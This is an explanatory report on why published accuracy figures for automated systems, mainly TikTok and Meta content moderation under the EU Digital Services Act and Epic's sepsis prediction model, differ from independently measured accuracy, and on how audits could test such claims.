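TikTok removed about 112 million posts in the European Union between July and December 2025, 93.8 per cent of them by software alone. The company says that 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. At that rate, the software wrongly removed about 2.5 million posts.

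The rate leaves out every harmful post that stayed up. It may also leave out many wrongful removals, depending on what "confirmed" means. In earlier reports, TikTok counted a removal as correct unless someone appealed and won, much as SoundThinking counts a gunshot alert as correct unless the police complain.

### From upload to removal

TikTok's software checks a post while only the uploader can see it. Image models look for objects such as the logos of extremist groups, while keyword lists and other models check text and sound. A matching tool compares the post with digital fingerprints of material the company has already banned. If the software finds a likely violation, it removes the post or sends it to a human moderator. TikTok (2023) said it reserved automatic removal for the most clear-cut cases. Moderators also review posts that users report and videos that reach a certain number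 of views.

Software now makes far more of these decisions alone. In the last three months of 2023 it removed 49 per cent of the 12.8 million items that TikTok took down under its community guidelines. The share was 68 per cent for mental health content but under 1 per cent for content about the safety of young people, which presumably needed more judgement. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives an overall share of 94.1 per cent for the first half of 2026. By then the number of human moderators covering the EU had fallen to 3,738, from 6,354 in October 2024.

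Some of this change may come from new ways of counting. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. The number for the second half was four times as high, although the company's European audience grew by only about 5 per cent in between. The higher number appeared in TikTok's first report to use a new EU template.

### What the law asks for

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must break these indicators down by language. The act does not define accuracy, so for the first two years each platform chose its own definition.

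The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced the template, which the largest platforms first used for July to December 2025. Platforms use the template to report the accuracy, precision and recall (also called sensitivity) of each automated system and to explain how they calculated these figures. Figures for their human moderators are optional.

The template does not specify how platforms should decide which removals were right. They can re-examine a random sample, rely on appeals or use some other method, provided they describe it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) presents a way to estimate the quality of moderation from existing records, but the method needs a target that the platform has set independently of its operational counts. Whether such a target exists depends on what the rules require platforms to publish.

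### What platforms have counted as correct

*Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?* (Zornetta, 2024) compared the first DSA reports of 19 large platforms and search engines. X gave the share of account suspensions that it later overturned, without separating automated suspensions from the rest. Google re-examined a sample of decisions. Meta described Facebook's and Instagram's systems without giving a rate, but has since published one.

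| Platform and period | Published figure | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, September 2023 | About 94% | Post not reinstated after an appeal |
| TikTok, October–December 2023 | 98.6% | Removal or restriction "upheld or maintained" |
| TikTok, July–December 2025 | 97.6% | Decision "confirmed as correct" |
| X, first DSA report | Overturn rates | Suspension not overturned |
| Google, first DSA report | Rate from a sample | Decision found right on re-examination |
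| Meta, July–September 2025 | Over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | Correct removals, out of all removals |

Of these methods, Google's is the most informative in principle, because it does not wait for complaints.

TikTok's error rate fell from about 6 per cent to 1.4 per cent in the last months of 2023, when the company started to count restrictions as well as removals. Its moderation probably did not improve that fast. In the last quarter it removed about 13 million videos and advertisements and restricted 60.7 million more items, for example by hiding them from users under 18. After appeals, it restored or lifted restrictions on 945,095 items. These reversals equal 7.3 per cent of removals, close to September's error rate, but 1.3 per cent of removals and restrictions combined, close to the new rate. The comparison is rough because the counts include human decisions, and TikTok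 warns that some appeals concerned decisions from an earlier period.

The report also gives error rates by country, from 0.4 per cent in Slovakia to 2.8 per cent in Greece. Slovenia's rate was four times Slovakia's, although the same group of moderators handles both languages. Because these rates are based on reversals, they don't show whether the software makes more mistakes on Slovenian posts or Slovenians appeal more often.

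Similar doubts apply to the latest figure, 97.6 per cent. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy rate of 99.1 per cent for the second half of 2024, and the company reported 99.2 per cent for the first half of 2025. The reported error rate has therefore tripled in six months, from 0.8 to 2.4 per cent. If "confirmed as correct" means that staff re-examined a sample, the new figure is an estimate of precision, and a more thorough check would be expected to find more errors. If it means that nobody appealed successfully, the company has only renamed the old measure. The software may also have become less accurate as it took on harder decisions.

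### Six error rates behind one report

Suppose a platform removes one million posts. Users appeal against 50,000 of the removals (5 per cent) and win 20,000 of those appeals (40 per cent). The platform divides 20,000 by one million, gets an error rate of 2 per cent and reports 98 per cent accuracy. It has counted all 950,000 removals that nobody appealed against as correct.

The true error rate depends on how often people appeal when the platform has made a mistake. Assume for simplicity that it decides every appeal correctly:

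| Share of wrongful removals appealed | True error rate | Share of correct removals appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 4% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 80% | 15% |

The platform would publish the same 98 per cent in every row. The last row is far-fetched, because people whose posts broke the rules would have to appeal six times as often as people whose posts did not. The error rate would be 40 per cent if both groups just appealed equally often. The report is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from 60 to 98 per cent, or lower if the platform wrongly rejects some appeals.

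TikTok reported that 98.6 per cent of its automated decisions were accurate in the last quarter of 2023, but it reversed many of the decisions that users appealed. It received 1,588,819 appeals from people who had uploaded content or advertisements, and it restored or lifted restrictions on 945,095 items. That is 59 per cent of the number of appeals, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same cases because of timing.

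Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, by Max Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, gives an example. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Davy takes this as a sign that Meta was wrongly removing more material. Yet an accuracy rate calculated in TikTok's way would hardly have changed, because actions and successful appeals rose by similar proportions.

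Facebook received this criticism in 2019, long before the DSA. Independent experts it had commissioned to assess its transparency reports recommended that it publish how often it reversed decisions on appeal, but not as its only public measure of accuracy. They also called for it to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents almost 50 million reversals as a benefit of the law to users. The reversals did benefit users, but their total is also roughly a minimum count of platforms' mistakes. It could rise because users had learned to appeal or because platforms had become more careless.

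### Appeals to outside bodies

Users in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body instead of relying on the platform's own review. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, has overturned more than half of the platform decisions it could examine.

TikTok's early experience was similar. In the second half of 2024 it received 173 such disputes, and outside bodies closed 59. They disagreed with TikTok in 17 of the 30 cases they decided (57 per cent) and agreed in 13. They closed the other 29 without a formal decision.

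That percentage can't be applied to ordinary removals. TikTok proactively removed about 18 million items in those six months, so fewer than one removal in 100,000 led to an outside dispute. People who go to this trouble are likely to have a better case than most. If TikTok's true error rate was the 0.9 per cent it reported, people with a good case must have been about 144 times as likely as others to get a decision from an outside body. If the true rate was 10 per cent, they need only have been about 12 times as likely. The higher error rate seems more plausible, but thirty decisions are too few to support a firm conclusion, and nobody has measured how much more likely people with a good case are to get a decision.

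The outside rate is not a strict upper limit on platforms' errors either. A platform may already have corrected its most obvious mistakes through its own appeals process, leaving harder cases for the outside body. Some disagreements may be about how to interpret a rule, with no clear mistake on either side.

### Meta's estimates of its mistakes

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. By August it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 per cent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

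A company can reduce its mistaken removals without making better decisions, by removing fewer posts. If 100 of its 1,000 removals are wrong, removing only 250 posts with the same precision would cut its mistakes by 75 per cent. Fewer users would have posts wrongly removed, but more harmful posts would stay up. Meta had deliberately narrowed its use of automated systems, so fewer removals probably explain part of its drop in mistakes.

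Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) was more useful because it gave a global estimate of precision for the first time. It estimated that more than 90 per cent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram were correct, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content, a rate calculated in the same way as the Metropolitan Police's false alerts per face scanned. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, 0.1 per cent would still be hundreds of millions.

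Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* shows that precision had since risen a little on Facebook, to about 91 per cent, and more on Instagram, to about 92 per cent, by the end of the first half of 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong may thus have fallen from as much as 13 per cent to 8 per cent. But these rates are quarterly averages, and a user could not have guessed from them that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions.

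TikTok's 97.6 per cent is higher than either of Meta's figures, but it is weak evidence of better moderation because Meta's figures cover all removals worldwide, while TikTok's covers automated decisions in the EU. A company that looks hard for its own mistakes also tends to publish a lower figure than one that waits for users to find them. Outsiders could judge Meta's estimates better if they knew how large its samples were and whether the reviewers could see the original decision.

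### Harmful posts that stay up

None of these rates measures sensitivity. Platforms have most often used the "proactive rate" to suggest that they catch harmful content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines this rate for hateful conduct as the share, out of all the violating content Meta acted on, that the company found before anyone reported it.

The calculation therefore excludes posts that Meta never acted on. If a platform has 1,000 hateful posts and removes 50, of which its software found 48 before any user did, the proactive rate is 96 per cent and the sensitivity is 5 per cent. The platform could raise its proactive rate by ignoring users' reports, since every post it removes after a report lowers the rate.

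The numbers in this example are close to what Facebook's staff once believed. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in which staff estimated that the company acted on perhaps 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech. Facebook's public reports at the time gave proactive rates of well over 90 per cent. The staff estimate is five years old and is weak evidence about Meta's present systems.

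Meta says that it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. According to Davy, leaked internal documents contained an estimate that 10 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue came from scammers. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view. Both figures could be right, because the 92 per cent is a share of only the scams that Meta removed, and it may have failed to remove many others.

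Users' reports reveal some of what the software misses. In the last quarter of 2023, people reported 63,308 separate items to TikTok as illegal, and the company acted on 24,210 of them, or 38 per cent. That count is a minimum, because it leaves out harmful posts that nobody reported or that users reported in other ways. People whose reports TikTok rejected made 221,090 appeals, and the company removed 12,976 items or LIVE streams as a result, about 6 per cent. The success rate for people defending their own posts was 59 per cent. Many of the original reports may have been unfounded, so the gap doesn't prove a bias towards leaving content up.

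Meta also samples posts that its software let through, to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. For nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, prevalence was 0.07 to 0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Reviewers would need to check 100,000 randomly chosen views to find about 75 violations, which helps explain why such estimates are expensive and outsiders rarely make their own.

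Prevalence is the best public guide to how much harmful material people see, but it does not measure sensitivity, the share of violating posts that a platform catches. If violating posts account for 0.08 per cent of views, the platform may have removed nearly all the violating posts that users uploaded, or very few if users uploaded little to begin with. To tell which, readers would need to know how many posts it removed and how many views those posts would otherwise have had.

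### Harmonised reports and paid audits

The template was supposed to help by requiring platforms to state their recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first round of reports from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Most of the accuracy, precision and recall figures were almost perfect, but YouTube reported a recall close to zero for content users had posted.

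YouTube's software is probably not that much worse than other platforms'. The template's request for recall "for automatically removed content" may partly explain the gap, because platforms can interpret it differently. A platform that looks only at removed posts will always get 100 per cent, because it counts no misses. A platform that divides its fully automatic removals by all violating posts could get a figure near zero if its software usually passes suspicious posts to human moderators. However YouTube calculated its figure, readers who compare it directly with the others could judge the platform that reported most candidly to be the least competent.

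The researchers also compared the reports with a public database to which platforms must send a record of each moderation decision. The eight platforms sent 630 million records for the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness, and some gave information in their reports that conflicted with the database. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days and then took a median of 31 days to submit a record. TikTok sent nothing on 36 days and had a median delay of nearly 18 days, while LinkedIn had almost no delay.

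Trujillo and colleagues review earlier studies that found an inconsistency in what platforms disclose. In their reports, X, Facebook and Instagram said they relied heavily on fully automated moderation, but the decisions they recorded in the database were not fully automated. If a platform can't say consistently which decisions its software made alone, outsiders can't know which decisions its accuracy rate covers.

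The new format did bring improvements. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that people can now easily compare how many decisions platforms make about, for example, scams or the protection of minors. It also says that researchers can check reports against the database at scale, which is how Trujillo's team found many of the discrepancies. But these checks can only show whether the two records agree, and they will agree even if a platform wrongly removes a post, as long as it enters the removal correctly in both.

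The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year and publish the result. Seventeen platforms and two search engines came under this duty for the first audit year, 2023–24, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*. The auditors assess compliance with the DSA, which on accuracy means checking that a platform has published and explained the indicators the law requires. They can do this without reviewing whether any of the removed posts broke the rules, so a clean audit report doesn't guarantee that a published accuracy rate is right. To test TikTok's 97.6 per cent, an auditor would have to draw a random sample of removals and have people judge them without seeing the original decisions.

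### Posts on which reviewers disagree

Platforms have a serious objection to such a test. In its 2019 response to the experts' recommendations, Facebook argued that ambiguous cases would complicate measures such as precision. Two careful people can disagree about whether a joke is harassment or a photograph is sexual without either making a factual mistake, whereas whether a gunshot happened is a question of fact.

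Meta's recent reports contain good evidence that prevalence estimates depend on how reviewers label the sampled posts. Estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent in late 2025. Meta attributes this apparent increase of about half to better training of its reviewers and changes in how they work, which led them to label the same kinds of posts differently.

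Disagreement of this kind can also distort precision. Suppose 95 per cent of a platform's removals are correct, and the reviewers who check them make the wrong call 5 per cent of the time in either direction. They will then approve 90.5 per cent of the removals:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The platform would report nearly twice as many mistakes as it had made. Some of the one in ten removals that Meta calls wrong may have been correct, and its checkers mistaken. Reviewers who can see the original decision may instead defer to it and miss real mistakes.

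The argument justifies ignoring a one-point difference between two platforms, but it doesn't justify publishing no estimate. Davy points out that Facebook was already using such measures internally in 2019, and Meta published its precision six years later, when difficult posts were no less ambiguous. Appeals have the same problem, because somebody still has to decide each one.

Platforms could instead have two reviewers judge each sampled removal separately, and publish how often they disagreed. If both thought that 4 per cent of the removals were wrong and they disagreed on another 8 per cent, precision by their judgement would be between 88 and 96 per cent, depending on how the platform counts the disputed posts.

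## Why does accuracy in use differ from accuracy in tests?

A detection system can fall short of its published accuracy because it makes more mistakes in use than in the test, or because the published figure and the auditors' figure measure different things. The two Essex tests of face recognition measured the same rate at the same threshold, so the software must have performed differently. In content moderation, an error rate based on successful appeals would differ from one based on a rechecked sample, even if both covered the same removed posts.

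Often both happen at once. An auditor can separate them by changing one thing at a time:

published figure − field figure = effect of changing the measure + effect of changing the conditions

The auditor finds the effect of the measure by calculating both kinds of figure from the same data, and the effect of the conditions by calculating one kind of figure from the test data and again from the field data. This requires saved records of the individual scores and outcomes. Hospitals often have these records, so software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a good case to study.

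### Changes in the data

A model learns which patterns went with real cases in its training data. If the population, the equipment or the way staff keep records changes, some of those patterns weaken or vanish, a problem called distribution shift.

*AI Gone Astray* (2022) measures how the accuracy of sepsis models declines over time. The researchers could not get two commercial models, made by Epic and Dascena, so they trained their own on the kinds of data each company said its model used. They tracked the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Over the years, AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.20 for the models based on Epic's data types and by 0.02 to 0.05 for those based on Dascena's. A major cause was that American hospitals switched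 to a new set of diagnosis codes in 2015. Retraining the models without diagnosis codes reduced the loss by 0.15.

To identify distribution shift, an auditor can keep the model and the definition of a real case fixed, compare accuracy across two periods or places, and remove the suspected input to see whether the gap closes. A move to a new site is not enough evidence of shift. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) used intensive-care records from two hospitals and found that splitting the data by hospital produced no loss of performance in well-tuned models. A fall in precision is not enough evidence either, because a lower base rate alone can cause it.

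### Models that tie in testing

Many different models often fit the same training data equally well. Training produces one of them partly by chance, and an ordinary test doesn't reveal how they differ because its examples come from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

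Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting point for training. On the standard test, average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so the best and worst models must have been at least about five points apart. A model's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images. The researchers found the same problem in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease, whose results varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

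The evidence for underspecification is that identically trained copies of a system lose different amounts of accuracy in use. If every copy gets worse by the same amount, the more likely cause is a mismatch between the training data and the task. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles. Any well-trained copy would learn to use the ink, because it predicted cancer in the training data. Outside auditors can rarely check for underspecification, since they would have to retrain the system several times.

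### Settings, versions and data feeds

A test result applies to one version of the software at one threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that, to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases with the same product, the University of Michigan needed a threshold score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases, and a reader of its results might have blamed the model.

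A log of the version and threshold behind each alert would show such changes. To measure their effect, an auditor can run two versions on the same cases. The hospitals in this study ran the old version in the background while the new one sent the alerts.

Live systems can also receive worse data than the tests used. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, studied a model that predicts a gut infection patients catch in hospital. On research records from 2019–20 its AUC was 0.778, and in live use the following year it was 0.767. The team then extracted the second year's data again from the research database, and the AUC for the same patients was 0.783. This allowed them to divide the gap:

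0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

The passing of a year therefore accounts for −0.005 of the gap and the live data feed for 0.016. The feed had failed on 10 of 356 days. In 46 hospital stays the live score differed from the later one by more than half the scale, and 41 of those stays included many days of failures. The overall gap was small enough to be chance, so the study is more useful for its method than for its result. When measured by how closely predicted risks matched actual outcomes, the change of year caused a larger loss than the feed. MiDAS had a cruder data fault, as it could not read scanned documents.

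### Staff who ignore alerts or defer to them

Most detection systems rely on people to act on their alerts. If a system catches 60 per cent of real cases and staff dismiss half of its correct alerts, only 30 per cent of cases are caught, unless staff spot some of the rest themselves. Staff have good reason to stop reading alerts that are usually wrong. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, Epic's sepsis model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

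Over-reliance is the opposite mistake, in which staff accept an alert they would have rejected on the evidence alone. It is harder to detect because, as with fraud scores, it can make the system look more accurate. If a false sepsis alert persuades a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, the patient may later count as a real case, because those orders are part of a common definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They think the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

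The best evidence would come from hiding alerts for a random share of cases and comparing what staff decide with and without them. If staff act on fewer real cases than the system flags, they are ignoring it. If they treat falsely flagged cases as real more often when they can see the alert, they are deferring to the system.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the electronic records software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model within that software. The model calculated a risk score every 15 minutes from data such as vital signs, test results and medical orders. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

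Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays, or 7 per cent. The model's AUC was only 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18 per cent of stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. Its precision was 12 per cent, so a flagged patient was less than twice as likely as the average patient to have sepsis.

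In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and that each hospital must tune the model first. Tuning does matter, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUC of 0.63 covers all thresholds, so the choice of threshold can't explain it. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had cited the same 183 patients to show that the model added little, because they were only 7 per cent of the sepsis cases. To find them, staff would have had to look into 6,971 alerts, or 38 for each patient.

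Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because the two sides measured different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing records, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. His team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. He thought Epic's definition was of little clinical use, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

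The timing of a score matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score may jump fifteen minutes later. A test that includes this later score will count it as a correct prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital system isolated this effect. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results in the last three rows of this table:

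| Evaluation of the first model | Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | Onset dated from clinicians' actions | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan, 2021 | Before clinicians intervened | 0.63 |
| Michigan, 2024 | Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Michigan, 2024 | Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Michigan, 2024 | Before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

When the researchers counted every score, the model did better at Michigan than Epic had claimed. The comparison is not exact, because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently, but it suggests that the model had not stopped working on Michigan's patients. The model was good at recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, but close to useless before doctors suspected it.

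Distribution shift also affected Epic's sepsis model. The onset of COVID-19 changed the mix of patients and led to the model's deactivation in April 2020, according to *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021). University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The low score was not unique to Michigan. Researchers at Northwell Health reviewed independent evaluations of Epic's tools and found a mean AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, TechTarget reports.

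The alerts may have been useful despite their poor accuracy. According to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, an independent study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, showed that sepsis warnings reach clinicians before symptoms become visible. An accuracy study doesn't measure whether earlier warnings help patients.

### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it had released the new model that August. The new model uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model, though the definition was two years old when Epic released that model. STAT's *Epic overhauls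 popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* also reports that Epic made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use.

The changes worked fairly well. Across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's results were consistent with Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers stopped counting predictions at the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. At 60 per cent sensitivity, its precision was 13 to 26 per cent, up from 7 to 14 per cent for the old version. Even at the health system with the highest precision, 74 per cent of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

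The 60 per cent figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, and sensitivity there would be 42 per cent if they counted as misses. However, an early warning is of little use to someone who is already septic on arrival.

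The choice of definition still matters a great deal. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently during 198,494 hospital visits in and around Boston and compared the same scores with three definitions:

| Definition and main use | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1, hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
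| Sepsis-3, clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, public health monitoring | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The choice of patients affected the AUC even more. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

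Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show that measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or predictions. They used 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, another Boston-area system. The usual method counts each stay once, comparing a sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset with other patients' highest scores over their whole stays. This gave an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62. Precision fell from 14.5 to 4 per cent, so the number of false alerts for every correct one rose from 6 to 24.

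The usual method overstates accuracy for two reasons. It ignores false alarms that sepsis patients set off long before onset, and it gives most other patients little time to set one off, because half of them left within five hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC dropped to 0.53, because an early false alarm could mute later alerts just as the patient was becoming septic.

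Many hospitals would probably get better figures than these. Tufts used the general version of the model without training it on local data. Dutta and colleagues, who also counted predictions over eight hours, measured 0.84 for a locally trained version. The right way to count depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch can reasonably count patients, while a nurse who must answer each alert needs to know how often an alert is correct.

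By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic's figures. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### How purchasing favours overestimates

Picking the product with the best test score can mislead a buyer even when every vendor tests honestly. Suppose ten vendors sell systems that each find 80 per cent of real cases, and each vendor tests its own system on 100 cases. Chance alone gives the results a standard deviation of four points, so the highest of the ten scores will be about 86 per cent on average. The buyer should expect a drop of about six points in use, although the system has not got worse. If each vendor had tested on 1,000 cases, the expected drop would be about two points.

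The effect persists even when some products really are better. If the true sensitivities also have a standard deviation of four points, the top scorer will average about 89 per cent in the test and 84 per cent in use, so the buyer will choose a good product but expect too much of it. Retesting the winner on new cases under the original conditions can identify this cause, because a score that was partly luck will fall, while a loss due to distribution shift will appear only when the conditions change.

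This explanation doesn't fit Epic very well. Wong and colleagues note that several rival sepsis models generally have better published results, yet Epic's runs in hundreds of hospitals. The model comes with records software those hospitals already use, so they may have chosen it more for convenience than for its accuracy.

Vendors also choose which figure to publish. From the Boston data, a vendor could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.94 by choosing the SEP-1 definition. It could also say that the model found 82 per cent of Sepsis-3 cases at a threshold of 9, without mentioning that 89 per cent of the patients flagged at that threshold did not have sepsis. A buyer who compares this vendor with a more candid one may choose the wrong product.

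Contracts can then reward vendors for the chosen figure instead of the result the buyer wants, as New York's contract for gunshot detection did. Hospitals may have a similar incentive, because federal agencies judge them on sepsis measures. A model that matches the official definition of sepsis could look valuable to managers even if its alerts come too late to help doctors.

### Which causes affect which systems

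In the table below, "demonstrated" means that tests or records show the cause affecting the results of at least one system of that type, though it may not explain the whole gap between a claim and an audit. "Plausible" means that the mechanism fits but nobody has isolated its effect.

| Cause | Gunshot detection | Face recognition | Fraud scoring | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures measure different things | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
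| Distribution shift | Plausible | Demonstrated, but not as the cause of the Essex gap | Plausible | Plausible |
| Underspecification | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible for learned models | Plausible |
| Changed threshold or version | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Plausible | Plausible |
| Faulty data or software | Plausible | Plausible | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
| Staff ignore alerts or defer to them | Plausible | Demonstrated in individual arrests | Plausible | Plausible |
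| Buyers select overestimates | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible for purchased systems | Plausible for purchased tools |

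## What makes an accuracy claim trustworthy, and who checks it?

An accuracy claim deserves trust if a test could have shown it to be wrong and the testers were free to publish what they found. Few of the claims in the earlier sections meet both conditions, and some of the audits don't either.

Evolv Express, a walk-through weapon scanner made by the Massachusetts company Evolv Technologies, has been the subject of a paid test, a public trial and a federal lawsuit. Schools, stadiums and hospitals use it in place of metal detectors. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to estimate the size, shape and composition of hidden objects, and Evolv advertised that it would detect all weapons without flagging phones and keys.

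### Designing a field audit

A school district that wants to know how well such a scanner works has to write down what it will count before anyone sees a result. For example, it must decide whether a pocket knife is a weapon, and whether an alert counts as false if a guard waves the student through without a search. If it decides afterwards, whoever writes the report can pick the answers that suit them. The district also needs a rule for cases that nobody can settle, which New York lacked for its gunshot alerts.

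Auditors can measure a weapons scanner's precision by searching the people who set off alerts. To estimate how many weapons it missed, they also have to search a random sample of the people who didn't. The searchers shouldn't know who set off an alert, because a guard who expects a weapon will look harder. Auditors can hide this by sending a random selection of people, flagged and unflagged, to a second desk where staff search everyone in the same way. Hiding the system's result is easier with fraud findings or removed posts, because auditors can delete it from each file before a reviewer opens it.

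Few students carry weapons, so even a large sample of students may include none who do. The district therefore needs seeded cases, in which staff carry disabled guns and knives through the scanner at times the guards don't know, much as Cambridge researchers sent actors past the cameras in Essex.

The results should include both misses and false alarms at each sensitivity setting the district might use, broken down by group. For a weapon scanner, the important groups are kinds of weapon and kinds of bag, while for face recognition they include ethnicity and sex. The auditors also need to record the exact software version and settings. After an update, the district should repeat at least the seeded trial.

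None of the audits in the earlier sections did all of this. The National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's face recognition came closest. It had known participants, a named version, and results by threshold and group, but it ran on recorded video.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers carry a gun through the scanner n times and it raises an alert every time. Its true miss rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of n passes without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the testers can ask how high p could be before a clean run of that length becomes implausible. The usual cut-off is a chance of 5 per cent:

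(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate could still be up to about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials the rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, so a million uses could produce about 3,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the trials alone can't show that.

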